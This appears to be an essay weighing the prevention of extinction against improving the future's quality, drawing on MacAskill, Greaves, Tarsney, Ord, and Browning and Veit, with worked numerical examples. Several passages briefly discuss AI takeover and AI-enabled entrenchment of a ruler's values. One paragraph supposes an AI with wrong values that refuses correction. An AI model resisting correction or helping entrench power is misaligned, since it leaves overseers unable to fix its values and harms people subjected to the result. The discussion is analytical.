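Most people don't want to die, so a government that came to understand the danger from AI or nuclear weapons might spend far more on preventing it. Few people feel as strongly about who gets the resources of other solar systems or about the legal rights of digital minds, and some would oppose such rights out of self-interest. This weaker concern is a reason these issues are neglected, and it may also make progress on them difficult.

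MacAskill and Trammell also ask which worlds we save when we prevent a catastrophe. Our world might, for example, be equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and, if it survives, reaches 19 percent of the best future's value. A badly run one has a 38 percent risk and reaches 1 percent. The average risk is still 20 percent and the average value still 10 percent, but 95 percent of the catastrophes happen in badly run worlds, so the futures we save are worth only 1.9 percent of the best on average. Perfect safety then adds about 0.4 percent of the best future's value instead of 2 percent.

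This is a reasonable worry about a world in which hostile powers keep coming close to nuclear war. The numbers are invented, though, and whether a world needs saving depends on luck as well as bad government. Most people's lives improved in the decades after the Cuban Missile Crisis, even though war had been very close.

In the supplement, MacAskill and Trammell also think that if humans alone died out, another species would more likely than not build a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. That would make extinction from nuclear war less of a loss, but it wouldn't help after an AI takeover, because the AI systems would still be there and could stop any successor. The argument is very uncertain, since as far as anyone knows a civilization has arisen only once. A nuclear war that killed every human would also kill many of the other species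 that might have replaced us.

The forum user jackva objects in *jackva's quick takes* that few projects predictably help with survival rather than with improving the future, or the reverse. Preventing a war between great powers, for example, does both, since it makes extinction less likely and avoids the brutal governments that such a war might bring to power. The objection applies less to a refuge that keeps a few thousand people alive, or to a law that protects digital minds from cruelty.

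### Would an improvement last?

Greaves and Tarsney ask which projects would do more good in the far future than bednets do now. Most of the projects with a fairly robust case are ways of reducing existential risk, although some are indirect. For example, better forecasting could reveal dangers earlier, and health systems could be improved in the more than half of countries that fall short of international standards for detecting and containing outbreaks.

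They find two plausible exceptions. The first is long-term investment by charities, like Franklin's. The second is settling space. As the universe expands, more galaxies move out of reach each year, so a civilization that set out sooner could end up permanently larger. But Bostrom thinks raising the chance that humanity ever settles space matters more than settling it sooner.

Greaves and Tarsney are doubtful about economic growth. If welfare on Earth eventually levels off, faster growth only gets people to that level sooner, which is what Ord calls an advancement. They are very uncertain about improving moral values and political institutions, because huge numbers of people have tried for thousands of years, often in opposite directions. Unlike extinction, which is permanent, a good constitution lasts only as long as people uphold it.

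AI could weaken this objection by allowing whoever controls it to make one set of values permanent. Greaves and Tarsney consider the possibility that liberal democracy, totalitarian surveillance or rule by a few rich families would last indefinitely once entrenched. If so, pushing the world towards democracy before then would have effects that last a very long time. The area is also more neglected than it looks, because many people oppose dictatorship but very few, according to MacAskill, study how to prevent a military coup carried out with AI.

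One could still argue for securing survival first and leaving improvements to the survivors, who will know more and may have much better AI to help them. MacAskill accepts that early work on distant problems will often prove irrelevant. If superintelligence arrives within about three years, he thinks new fields of research may not produce anything in time. But waiting works only for problems the survivors can still fix, and they might not be able to remove a ruler whose AI controls the army, for example.

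### Whose idea of a good future?

People also disagree about what the best future would be. One person might want a galaxy full of happy digital minds, while another would be horrified by that and prefer a few billion humans living in peace on Earth. If these views are equally reasonable, there may be no single best future against which to measure the fraction we achieve. MacAskill replies that someone who doubts there are objective moral truths can still use the values she would hold after careful reflection. Each person could then do the calculation, but their answers might still differ.

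In practice, he thinks we shouldn't choose a final goal now. He wants humanity to reach what he calls viatopia, a state in which it can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish and people would make major decisions after careful thought. Aiming for this makes his proposal more modest and less controversial, but brings it closer to ordinary work on existential risk, since viatopia requires survival.

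The opposite of viatopia is the entrenchment scenario of Greaves and MacAskill, in which a ruler uses AI to make his values permanent. The AI does exactly what he wants. Humanity survives, but people might live in fear, or without any say in how they live, for as long as the system lasts. Even a well-meaning ruler could do enormous harm. If a European king in 1700 had made the morals of his time permanent, slavery might never have ended.

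A permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, because humanity could never escape it. In MacAskill's model it usually counts as survival with low quality, since only futures within a tenth of a percentage point of zero count as failing to survive. This difference in classification can greatly affect a comparison between survival and quality, even though it doesn't change how bad the tyranny is.

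Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and survivors have a 20 percent chance of ending up under a tyranny worth minus 10 percent of the best future. Otherwise they live in a free society worth 15 percent. The average value of survival is again 10 percent. Ruling out the tyranny would raise it to 15 percent, which adds 0.04 to the expected value of the future, twice as much as guaranteeing survival would. If the chance of tyranny were only 5 percent, ruling it out would add 0.01, and guaranteeing survival would add almost three times as much.

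Making AI obedient protects people from a takeover by AI, but not from the person giving the orders. MacAskill therefore wants advanced AI to have good values and also to let people correct it. An AI system that refused to help with a coup would make entrenchment much harder. But a system with the wrong values that refused to let people change them could entrench those values itself.

### Will the future be good?

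All of these calculations assume that the future will be good on balance if humanity survives. In April 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week on MacAskill's essays, announced in Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026). One participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* expected that future people would redesign themselves and their descendants, and that evolutionary pressure would shape their beliefs, making them so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral. Moorhouse replied that the series had left out bad futures to keep its argument focused, not because they were very unlikely.

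In MacAskill's model, if the future's expected value is zero, guaranteeing survival adds nothing, while improving the future could still add a great deal. But if our descendants will change greatly, it is hard to see how anything we do now could reliably improve their lives.

The lives of animals are a more specific reason for doubt. Browning and Veit, in *Longtermism and Animals*, another chapter of the 2025 collection, point out that there are more than 100,000 vertebrates for every human, most of them fish. Every year people raise and kill about 70 billion chickens, 1.5 billion pigs, a billion sheep and goats, and 300 million cattle. Many of the chickens grow so fast that they go lame, and many sows live in stalls too small to turn around in. Browning and Veit think most farmed animals probably have lives worse than never existing.

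Those animals number about 73 billion a year, or nine for each person alive, so a fairly small amount of suffering per animal could outweigh human happiness. If each animal suffers over its whole life as much as an average person enjoys in 40 days, their suffering equals all human happiness that year. If an animal's suffering counts for only a hundredth as much, it offsets 1 percent of that happiness. Nobody knows the right weight, so Browning and Veit want research on comparing welfare between species.

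It is even less clear whether happiness outweighs suffering among wild animals. Many species have thousands of young, most of which die almost at once, and several writers have concluded that suffering dominates in nature. Browning and Veit doubt this, though they agree that wild animals suffer a great deal.

Today's numbers are only weak evidence about the far future. People might stop eating meat, or grow it without animals. They might take farm animals to other planets for food, or make planets habitable and fill them with wildlife. Digital minds could outnumber all animals, since the Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. How people treat chickens is worrying evidence about how they would treat digital minds that were useful to them and unable to object.

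On Ord's framework, the value of ending factory farming depends on whether it would end anyway. If it would, ending it ten years sooner spares about 730 billion land animals, however long humanity lasts. But if it would otherwise continue for ever, the gain from ending it grows with every later year. According to Tremlett's thread of authors' summaries, Browning and Veit therefore think changing people's values may do more for animals than any single reform, particularly if AI is about to make today's values permanent.

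The answer also depends on how much suffering counts relative to happiness. In the collected essays, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count 4 to 10 times as much. Suppose four fifths of future lives are happy and the rest are miserable to the same degree. This future is clearly good if happiness and suffering count equally, neutral if suffering counts 4 times as much, and very bad if it counts 10 times as much. But MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. He therefore suspects that making good futures better matters more than preventing terrible ones, though he is far from certain.

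If the best possible future is worth 1 and the future we would get by surviving is worth minus 0.05, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 100 percent would lower the future's expected value from minus 0.04 to minus 0.05. Someone who believed this would have no reason to save humanity for the sake of the far future. She could still be a longtermist because, as *Animals and Longtermism* argues, concern for all sentient beings can also make the distant future a priority. But she would try to improve the future instead, and she would still have reason to prevent nuclear war and an AI takeover, since either could harm people alive now and leave suffering minds behind.

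If later people can judge the future better than we can, that is a good reason to prefer survival when we are unsure whether the future will be good. If they found that it contained more misery than happiness, they could end factory farming, stop creating digital minds or even decide to have no more children, whereas extinction now would leave no one to make the choice. This reason is weaker if the people in charge don't bear the suffering themselves. Farm animals have had no say in whether factory farming continues, and digital minds or the subjects of an entrenched ruler might have no say in how they are treated.
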